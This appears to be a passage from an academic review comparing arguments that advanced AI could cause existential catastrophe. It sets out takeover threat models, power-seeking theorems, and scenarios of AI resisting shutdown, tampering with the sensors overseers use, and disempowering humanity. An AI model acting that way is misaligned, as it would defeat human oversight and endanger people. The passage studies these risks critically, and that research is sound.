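Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, although they say their challenges also apply to shorter periods.

The long horizon makes premise 1 much easier to accept. Some critics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. These may be good reasons to expect a delay of decades, but to reject premise 1 over thousands of years, a critic would need a reason to think that no other method will work either, or that a ban will last.

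It also makes premise 2 easier to accept, because small risks add up. Suppose oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously in any year, independently of other years. The probability of at least one failure is about 5 percent over 50 years and 95 percent over 3,000. Bans face the same problem, and Cappelen and colleagues note that none of their examples of learning from accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

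Someone could accept both premises and still expect several safe centuries, so one can't directly compare a probability based on this argument with Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070.

### Four layers and their probabilities

Cappelen and colleagues picture the four stories as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the study of accidents. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and disaster gets through only if it finds a hole in every slice. Humanity survives if any one layer works. Let t, c, a and o be the probabilities that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the layers before it have failed. Then:

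P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)

The paper works this out for five imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
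| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. A sixth person, who puts every layer somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, should get a result between about 32 and 81 percent. (The preprint gives the lower figure as 24 percent, which is an arithmetical slip.)

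These numbers are illustrations, but Cappelen and colleagues conclude from them that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus will save us. To put the probability of destruction below 5 percent, that person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau does. Whether this is too confident depends on how strong the objections to those two stories are.

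The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. If alignment has failed, the overseers face machines that may be working against them, so oversight is less likely to succeed than it would be in general. A reader who estimates each layer separately and then multiplies will probably get too low a figure for destruction. On the other hand, Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be more than four stories, and a fifth layer with a probability of 0.5 would halve every figure in the last column.

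### Svarc's defence of alignment

Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, admires this classification but thinks the case against one of the stories, alignment, is weak. In *Defending Alignment*, he argues that the objections to alignment do not show that it is unreasonable to give that story a probability of 0.9, as the strong optimist does.

One objection was that AI systems will serve some people against others, and so conflict with humans. Svarc points out that nation-states do this too. Before we took a powerful state's conflicts as a serious reason to expect the destruction of humanity, we would still want an account of how they would lead to it, perhaps through nuclear weapons and the kind of people who control them. Cappelen and colleagues give no such account for AI.

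Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. Even if AI systems seek power, they may also have other goals, such as avoiding violence or deferring to people. The objection depends on the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc finds no argument for that claim in the paper.

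Svarc then turns to the paper's evidence that current alignment methods don't work. The paper mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Some of the evidence is a set of cases in which Rohin Shah and colleagues found systems pursuing unintended goals. In one, a language model asks the user a needless question before doing a sum. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem, and warn that the examples are little evidence of how common it is. The rest is a DeepMind spreadsheet of almost 100 failures. Svarc says about half of them are older than the method they are supposed to discredit. He adds that more worrying examples exist and that a better argument could use them.

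Finally, he accepts that companies won't be satisfied with machines that ignore people. But he thinks they have even stronger reasons not to build machines that want to destroy people.

Svarc is right that the paper leaves a gap between conflict and destruction. But his comparison with states makes AI look safer than it may be. A state consists of people and depends on their work, so it would destroy itself if it destroyed humanity. An advanced AI system might eventually be able to function without people.

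After discussing oversight, Cappelen and colleagues raise another objection to alignment, which Svarc doesn't address. Alignment methods are fallible too, and over thousands of years they would have to work for every system capable of destroying humanity. If they failed once, only oversight would be left. This gives some support to their doubts about alignment in the very long run, but is a much weaker reason to expect disaster this century.

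How much Svarc's criticism matters depends on the other estimates. If the moderate optimist raises the estimate for alignment from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of destruction falls from 6.25 to 1.25 percent, well below the 5 percent that Cappelen and colleagues defend. If the pessimist raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of destruction falls from 65.6 to 7.3 percent.

### Where the same doubt goes

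Although the two arguments are equally short, a reader with a particular doubt may have to object to a different premise in each.

| Doubt | Müller and Cannon's list | Cappelen and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever build such powerful AI | Premise 1 | Premise 1 |
| People will be able to control it | Premise 1 | Premise 2, through oversight |
| Great intelligence brings good goals | Premise 2 | Premise 2, through alignment |
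| Developers will probably give it harmless goals | Neither premise | Premise 2, through alignment |

The last doubt is common. Someone who has it can accept everything on Müller and Cannon's list but will give premise 2 on the other list a low probability. Müller and Cannon's version leaves out how likely harmful goals are and what a machine would do to achieve them. Without those steps, "intelligence" is the main link between the two premises, so Müller and Cannon naturally looked for the fault in that term.

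Cappelen and colleagues put almost everything that happens after the arrival of powerful AI into a single conditional premise. They deliberately set aside how the destruction would come about, whether through weapons, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of economic power. Their survival stories add some detail, but only about what might prevent a disaster. The stories are also meant to shift the burden of proof, so that optimists have to explain how humanity will survive. Svarc observes that one could equally negate each story to get a list of doom stories, and a pessimist would then have to explain why all of them will come true.

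The short list also makes it hard to see where deliberate misuse belongs. Cappelen and colleagues define technical plateau so that it rules out both AI that might destroy humanity on its own and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. If both plateaus fail, a terrorist group might have an obedient system with no hostile goals. Alignment as Cappelen and colleagues describe it wouldn't clearly prevent the disaster, and neither would oversight designed only to detect machines with destructive goals. Carlsmith avoids this problem by leaving misuse out of his estimate.

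## How two critics, Thorstad and Grace, restate the argument

A critic has to restate an argument before attacking it, and can easily attribute stronger claims to its defenders than they made. Thorstad attacks two reconstructions in separate papers. *Against the singularity hypothesis* is about the rapid growth in intelligence that matters most in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments, and a later paper is about power-seeking, which matters most in Carlsmith's. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes out the whole argument in three steps and lists the gaps she sees in each.

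### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis by three features. The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. Its growth accelerates for a long time. The result is a discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He disputes only the claim about growth, and grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Other critics dispute both of these assumptions.

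Thorstad thinks even exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. He says most defenders have in mind hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, 18 months after the crossover in Bostrom's illustration. Hyperbolic curves have misled people before. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

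This definition requires more than Chalmers does. His amplification premise allows decades between AI+ and AI++, so a thousandfold increase over 20 years would be fast enough for him. His conclusion also holds only if there are no defeaters, and he counts an energy shortage as one, whereas Thorstad counts limited resources as evidence against the hypothesis. The definition fits Bostrom better, but Thorstad says he argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is "highly likely", when Bostrom says only that he thinks it more likely than a slow one.

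### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad finds the hypothesis implausible to begin with, so he asks for strong evidence before giving it much credence. He doesn't think it is enough that nothing in physics rules out the predicted growth. He then gives four reasons to expect machine intelligence to grow more slowly.

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as it goes on, and compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity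 fell eighteenfold, because companies put so much more money and labour into them. He doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

Growth can also run into bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process will never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that people could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden thousandfold increase, but research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year, leaving people little time to react to warning shots.

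There are also physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers are now 33 million times as intelligent.

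Some of this evidence depends on the scale used. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a given opponent increase about tenfold each decade. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. That supports Thorstad's demand that defenders explain what they mean by "intelligence", but it weakens his claim that the gains have been merely linear.

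Defenders had already answered Thorstad's point about research. As he acknowledges, Tom Davidson and David Roodman had built diminishing research productivity into their models of growth. Progress can still speed up as research gets harder, but only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose AI systems do all the research, each doubling of their intelligence doubles the effort they supply per year, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, the second takes 0.75 years, the third takes 0.56, and intelligence increases a thousandfold in less than four years. If each doubling requires three times as much effort, the second takes 1.5 years, the third takes 2.25, and a thousandfold increase takes about 113 years.

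For chips, an eighteenfold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 percent more effort than the last. If a doubling in hardware let AI systems supply at least 15 percent more research effort, they could keep up the pace of doubling by themselves. So the record on chips doesn't rule out accelerating growth, and Thorstad's case depends heavily on his claim that extra computing power adds little intelligence.

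### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad objects that this samples the growth curve at a single point, and a favourable one, since the easiest discoveries in computing had not yet been made. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries, Thorstad says, were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. And it isn't obvious that the systems Turing designed could design anything themselves, though the argument requires each system to design the next.

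Replying to Bostrom, Thorstad accepts that better emulations, more hardware and more reading would improve a machine, but sees no reason to think they would make it superintelligent. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. (No single person has read it all, though, so this is weak evidence about a mind that had.) Bostrom also suggests that one software insight might be enough, or that a machine might start improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these suggestions only restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

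Thorstad objects more specifically to Bostrom's illustration, in which a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. He argues that effort was not constant, because the work needed to keep chips improving rose eighteenfold, and that intelligence did not double whenever the number of transistors did. With these corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This is a good objection to the illustration, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's more general claim that effort could outpace moderately rising recalcitrance.

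Thorstad commends arguments that don't rely on a singularity, such as Carlsmith's, but says they have more to prove. Slower growth gives rivals time to compete for power, which makes it harder to see how one system could rule the world. Weaker systems would also have more trouble causing an existential catastrophe. He notes that, on an increasingly common view, even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. And if the threat is distant, later generations may be better placed to deal with it. The point about a single ruler largely doesn't affect Carlsmith's argument, which allows many systems to disempower people together. The point about later generations concerns what to do now, not whether a catastrophe will happen. But how weaker systems could disempower everyone is a serious question for Carlsmith's premise 5.

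### Three claims about power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes Carlsmith's argument using the six premises from its shorter version, which he names Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. He also makes them unconditional, as he says in a footnote, so the later ones look weaker than they do in Carlsmith's version. This change matters little to his objection, which concerns what supports Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking rather than how probable they are. Both premises depend on instrumental convergence.

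Bostrom wrote that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad splits this sentence into two claims and adds a third.

1. **Goal Realization.** Certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things.
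3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to gain permanent control of humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the rest. So even if power would be extremely useful to an AI system, a defender of the argument still has to show that the system would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

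Carlsmith's own example was that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, which is easy and, as he describes it, hurts nobody. Robbing the bank might be just as easy, but it would hurt people. The two examples suggest that how much power an agent seeks depends both on how easily it can get that power and on how much it minds harming others. Carlsmith discusses the first factor at length, and Thorstad is right that the argument also needs a claim about the second.

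Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is nevertheless a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. Suppose developers deploy a thousand different systems and ten of them would try to take over the world. It would be false that a wide range of agents were likely to do so, but those ten might be enough to make Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises true. Several systems might also each seek a moderate amount of power and together leave humans with very little. A defender could therefore reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad words it and still accept Carlsmith's conclusion, but would have to explain why the few dangerous systems would succeed when the others might help to stop them.

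### From misalignment to catastrophe

Thorstad reconstructs the usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from two premises: humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would be likely to pursue certain things far enough to disempower humanity. He thinks the second premise is plausible only if "misaligned" means something very strong. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to care much too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss.

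The evidence for misalignment comes mostly from small failures. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse failure, in which a superintelligent system told to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours to test more drugs.

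Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape detection, but he doubts that it will be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that Russell's story is easy to believe of a machine that follows a simple formula, but that language models understand instructions much better than such a machine would. When he put the cancer case to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, it refused to infect anyone and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives. He also argues that training on a broader range of situations leaves fewer ways for a goal to go wrong, and that many of the known failures involve very simple systems.

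The conversation shows that a model can give the right moral reasons when asked, but not that an agent would act on them while pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Häggström's distinction between accepting a moral claim and caring about it applies here too. In the 2024 version of the paper, Thorstad treats understanding and motivation separately. He allows that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would lack moral motivation, but says that defenders have to argue for this claim rather than assume it. He also describes a "wise fool problem", in which many accounts of dangerous AI make the system clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to recognise reasons not to. Müller and Cannon had a similar complaint.

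### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known attempt to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which brings a reward, with later rewards counting for less. In their sense, a state gives the agent more power if the agent can expect to do better from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Roughly, they prove that if one state offers every option that another does, possibly under different labels, it gives the agent at least as much power for most ways of assigning the rewards. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options tends to be the best choice.

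"Most" here means most of the possible ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. If only the final state matters, entering the room is best in four of them and switching off is best in two. If the room had nine places to settle and all ten rewards were different, switching off would be best in only one case in ten.

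Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They extrapolate from the theorem to conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad raises three objections to using these results in the argument for catastrophe.

Thorstad calls the first objection premise shifting, because the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. It may help explain why an agent already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but it doesn't show that many agents would try to disempower humanity. "Power" in the theorem means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek that to save the whales. Keeping one's options open also doesn't obviously require disempowering people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow,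 who argues that disempowering people might even close some options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

The objection about threat durability is that a problem poses little risk if developers can easily fix it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single state of being switched off with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. In the small example above, replacing the switched-off state with a Dreamland of 100 states gives the agent 102 places to end up, including the two in the room. If all the rewards are different, the best place is in Dreamland in 100 out of every 102 ways of assigning them. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, about 98 percent of agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

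A defender can accept this, in which case developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Or the defender can say that an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like doing so in another, and would value all 100 states about equally. Thorstad finds the second reply more sensible, but it means the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number. A defender might answer that we should count only differences an agent could plausibly care about, and that the outside world contains far more of these than Dreamland does. That seems reasonable, but it requires an assumption about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

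Thorstad's third objection, motivational inertness, is about the shuffling itself. Given the choice of helping an old lady across the street or robbing her, he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a thief, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. How an agent is likely to act depends on how it came to have its values, and the model includes neither learning nor training.

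This objection is strong against arguments that infer which goals AI systems will have by counting the possible goals, as Erhardt's version does. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which relies mainly on the ways training could produce unintended goals.

An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to describing a catastrophe. They divide the universe into regions and show that an agent which doesn't care what happens in one region won't mind draining its resources, and will prefer to do so if it expects to achieve more with them elsewhere. Any people living in that region would be harmed. But this conclusion assumes that the agent doesn't care about them, and Thorstad says the theorem adds little to ordinary discussions of how to weigh competing values.

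### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to the 2024 version of the paper and to Gallow. He agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to give one.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His agent always maximises expected utility, and its goals are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that a second does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and would even accept a small risk to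 get there. Survival fits this account, with some idealisation, because a machine that is still running can usually get the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well.

This argument for survival avoids the Dreamland objection because it neither counts states nor treats one set of outcomes as equivalent to another after relabeling. Dreamland contains many outcomes, but not the ones in the room, so neither Dreamland nor the room offers more power than the other in this stricter sense.

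The stricter sense also leaves many real choices unranked, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents will do. Which of two options gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally probable. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is perfectly happy with the rest will take the first option, because it guarantees a good result and the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants exactly one outcome will take the second, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

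Incompleteness matters less when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. But if future AI systems live in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little about them from instrumental convergence. His result therefore supports Bostrom's scenario, with one machine far ahead of everyone else, better than Carlsmith's scenario of many systems. It also connects Thorstad's two criticisms, because if Thorstad is right that intelligence will not explode, fewer machines will have the chance of nearly absolute power that makes seeking power most attractive.

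Tarsney's proofs support something like Goal Pursuit, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several people are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another are more likely to conflict. But he says that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, which is a good reason not to insist on "most agents" as the standard.

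### Grace's basic case

Grace focuses less on any one premise than on the gaps in each step. She warns that the gaps she lists may be fillable, and that others may already have filled them. Her version of the argument, which she calls the basic case, is as follows.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
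3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it, quickly or gradually.

Every step of Grace's basic case begins with "if", so a reader can accept it without believing that superhuman AI will arrive by a certain date, or at all. In this respect it assumes less than Carlsmith's version, but in others it assumes more. It requires that any given system is likely to be goal-directed, whereas Carlsmith needs only strong incentives to build some planning systems. It also requires the systems to want something as bad as an empty universe, while in Carlsmith's version people could lose control to systems with much milder goals. And it concludes that a bad future is very likely, whereas Bostrom's summary says that extinction could easily happen. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes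 a similar argument about competent agents with the wrong goals as only one of its ten, so a reader who rejects it has nine others to consider.

### Systems that are only roughly goal-directed

Grace's main objection to the first step is that "goal-directed" can mean different things. An agent that maximises a utility function, as Tarsney's does, has a reason to control anything that might affect the result. But a system can reliably bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to further it. She imagines a house-tidying robot that follows an enormous number of rules about what to do in each position. It would keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier or trying to become a better maximiser.

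She thinks customers may prefer systems like this, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers tend to do things their owners don't want, companies have a commercial reason not to build them. The world might contain many systems that behave like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, and none of them would invent nanotechnology to control people's brains, because they don't do that kind of thing.

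Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that the argument doesn't need maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. They argue that people will want AI to do things humanity currently can't, such as preventing every disease. A system that reliably did something so difficult would almost by definition have to find new methods, many of which would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

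This works well for very hard objectives that people hand over as a whole. It works less well if people can divide the task, have one system propose experiments and another check for side effects, and decide for themselves what to do next. Jenner and Treutlein say they would count the people and the AI together as a goal-directed system. But that system then includes people who can refuse to carry out a plan, though they may not recognise a dangerous one.

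### How wrong a goal can be

The second step assumes that a goal close to human values could still be disastrous. Grace replies that human values span a range, because people differ and the same person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. A future run by an AI whose values fell within this range, she argues, might be no worse than one run by other humans. She also questions Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile and that leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace says that leaving out the nose would also ruin a drawing of a face, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave it out.

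Jenner and Treutlein think a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere is fairly safe. They worry more about a goal that is right in ordinary cases but completely wrong in unusual ones. Their main example is a system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people reward what looks good to them, they argue, training will not teach the system to distinguish good outcomes from ones that only look good.

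Both kinds of goal might look equally accurate on average. Suppose one is 1 percent wrong in each of a hundred situations, while the other is exactly right in 99 and disastrously wrong in the last. A system that picks the situation its goal rates highest will choose something nearly as good as possible under the first goal, but may choose the disaster under the second. The reply also applies to faces. A program that copies photographs will produce normal faces, but searching for the image that a face detector rates most highly produces something that doesn't look like a face. Grace's comparison is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate people than about systems that search for the highest-scoring result.

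Grace also argues that AI systems with short-term goals may have little reason to take over the world, an objection that doesn't depend on how accurately they learn. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for better training, and most human plans cover years rather than centuries. Jenner and Treutlein reply that if a takeover needs less than a year, a goal spanning a few years is long-term enough. They are right if a system can take over that quickly, but whether it can again depends on how powerful a single system becomes.

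### Whether intelligence is enough to win

Grace begins her criticism of the third step by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people discovered and shared. She argues that we similarly shouldn't expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human to outdo a whole society by itself. The Manhattan Project did not become quick work when the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

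An AI system would also need access to what society provides. It may have no legal rights, its owners may keep the money it earns, and people who can't check its values have a reason not to trust it with important jobs. In some tasks, it may not be able to do much better than humans, or than humans with good software. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring power either. Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats and that Mensa isn't a major force in the world.

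These are good objections to the idea that the first superhuman machine would quickly take over. But Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. If human power comes mainly from knowledge and cooperation, a large population of such systems could have the same advantages, as Bales and colleagues suggested. Her objections therefore weaken Bostrom's version, in which one machine gets far ahead, more than they weaken Carlsmith's.

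Jenner and Treutlein change the premise instead of defending it. They say that people will keep building more capable systems because some of their goals are very difficult and competition makes others harder. If both sides in an election use AI to place their advertisements, each will want a better system than the other's. Eventually, they argue, some system will be capable of overpowering humanity, even if the first superhuman systems are not. This version is easier to accept because it has no deadline, but people will also have changed by then. Grace points out that they will have better tools, including AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, so a system that could defeat the world of 2022 might not be able to defeat the world in which it is built.

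## The premises side by side

Jenner and Treutlein changed Grace's third premise and kept her conclusion. They could do this because a differently worded premise can sometimes play the same role in an argument. The premises of an argument from advanced AI to existential catastrophe must fill seven such roles.

In the table below, a "premise" is a stated step that a version's conclusion needs. A "supporting reason" helps someone believe a premise, but a different reason could replace it. A "background assumption" is taken for granted but not listed. An "absent" point is neither stated nor presupposed.

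The Bostrom column follows his one-page summary in *Superintelligence*, and the Müller and Cannon column follows the argument they criticise. Thorstad criticises the argument from power-seeking, which he takes from Carlsmith.

| Job | Chalmers | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Müller and Cannon | Cappelen and colleagues | Thorstad's target | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems arrive | Premises 1 to 3 | Background assumption | Premise 1 | Premise 1 | Premise 1 | Premise (Possibility) | Background assumption |
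| People build and deploy them | Background assumption | Background assumption | Premises 2 and 4 | Background assumption | Premise 1 | Premise (Incentives) | Background assumption |
| They are agents with goals | Absent | Background assumption | Premises 1 and 2 | Background assumption | Background assumption | Premise (Possibility) | Premise 1 |
| Their goals are bad enough | Absent | Premise (they could be) | Premise 3 | Premise 2 (they could be) | Premise 2 | Premise (Alignment Difficulty) | Premise 2 |
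| They seek power | Absent | Premise | Premise 4 | Absent | Supporting reason | Premise (Power-Seeking) | Background assumption |
| They succeed, and people do not correct them | Absent | Premise (they could succeed) | Premise 5 | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise (Disempowerment) | Premise 3 |
| The result is a catastrophe | Absent | Background assumption | Premise 6 | Background assumption | Background assumption | Premise (Catastrophe) | Premises 2 and 3 |

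Chalmers's column is mostly empty because his argument stops at superintelligence. The only two kinds of premise that the other six versions all share are one about AI having bad goals and one about AI succeeding. A good objection to either would therefore matter to all six, although the premises differ a great deal in strength from version to version.

The table doesn't record conditions, so the columns for Carlsmith and Thorstad's target look alike, even though Thorstad makes every premise unconditional.

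### Explosive growth

Chalmers's argument needs machine intelligence to keep compounding until it reaches AI++, so this growth is part of his third premise. In Bostrom's summary, it is a reason to think that the first superintelligence could get a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith treats it only as something that would make matters worse.

Carlsmith writes that rapid growth would leave people less time to respond and put society in greater upheaval. It would also make a lead of a few months a larger advantage, because more would happen in those months. But he thinks people's position would be tenuous at any speed of growth if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways and drove most scientific and economic progress.

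Someone who expects AI to pass the human level and then improve steadily for decades, with no explosion, may be able to accept all of Chalmers's premises, because "soon after" means within decades. Only someone who expects the gains to run out before AI++ has to reject his third premise. Steady growth counts against the decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's argument and mainly lowers the probability of premise 5 in Carlsmith's.

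Müller and Cannon call their first premise the singularity claim, but it doesn't specify a rate of growth. Someone who expects steady progress would have to object instead to the part of the premise that says superintelligent AI would be out of human control. Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years, so a few extra decades make almost no difference to their premise 1. Those decades might give people time to improve oversight, though, which would count against premise 2. Grace's third premise allows AI systems to take control gradually, so expecting steady progress hardly affects it.

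### Possible goals and likely goals

In Bostrom's summary and Müller and Cannon's version, the premise about goals is the orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence could go with harmful goals. Carlsmith's premise is that systems without dangerous tendencies will be much harder to build than systems that have them but are still attractive to deploy. Grace's is that the outcomes goal-directed AI systems aim for will probably be very bad.

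Carlsmith's premise does not require the whole orthogonality thesis. It would be enough if capable systems could have the goals that training tends to produce, even if many stranger goals were incompatible with intelligence. Bales and colleagues give the thesis an even smaller role, using it only to answer the objection that the motives of highly capable machines might come to resemble ours.

Someone who believes that sufficiently intelligent machines will discover what is right and act on it rejects premise 2 on Müller and Cannon's list. The belief also counts against premise 2 on Grace's list, because machines that wanted what is right would presumably not want something as bad as an empty universe.

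This kind of optimism mainly affects premise 6 on Carlsmith's list, which he gives his highest credence. He discusses such optimism only after asking whether AI systems will have disempowered humanity, because a machine with excellent values might still take power without anyone's permission. If someone is sure that such machines would create a wonderful future but agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, their probability of disempowerment stays at 5.4 percent while their probability of catastrophe falls almost to zero.

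Carlsmith doesn't expect machines to converge on good goals because those goals are objectively right. He gives the example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. As it gets more intelligent, it won't see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "ought". He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents might converge on good goals because cooperation benefits them. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this once AI systems were much more powerful than people, since they might gain little by being nice to us.

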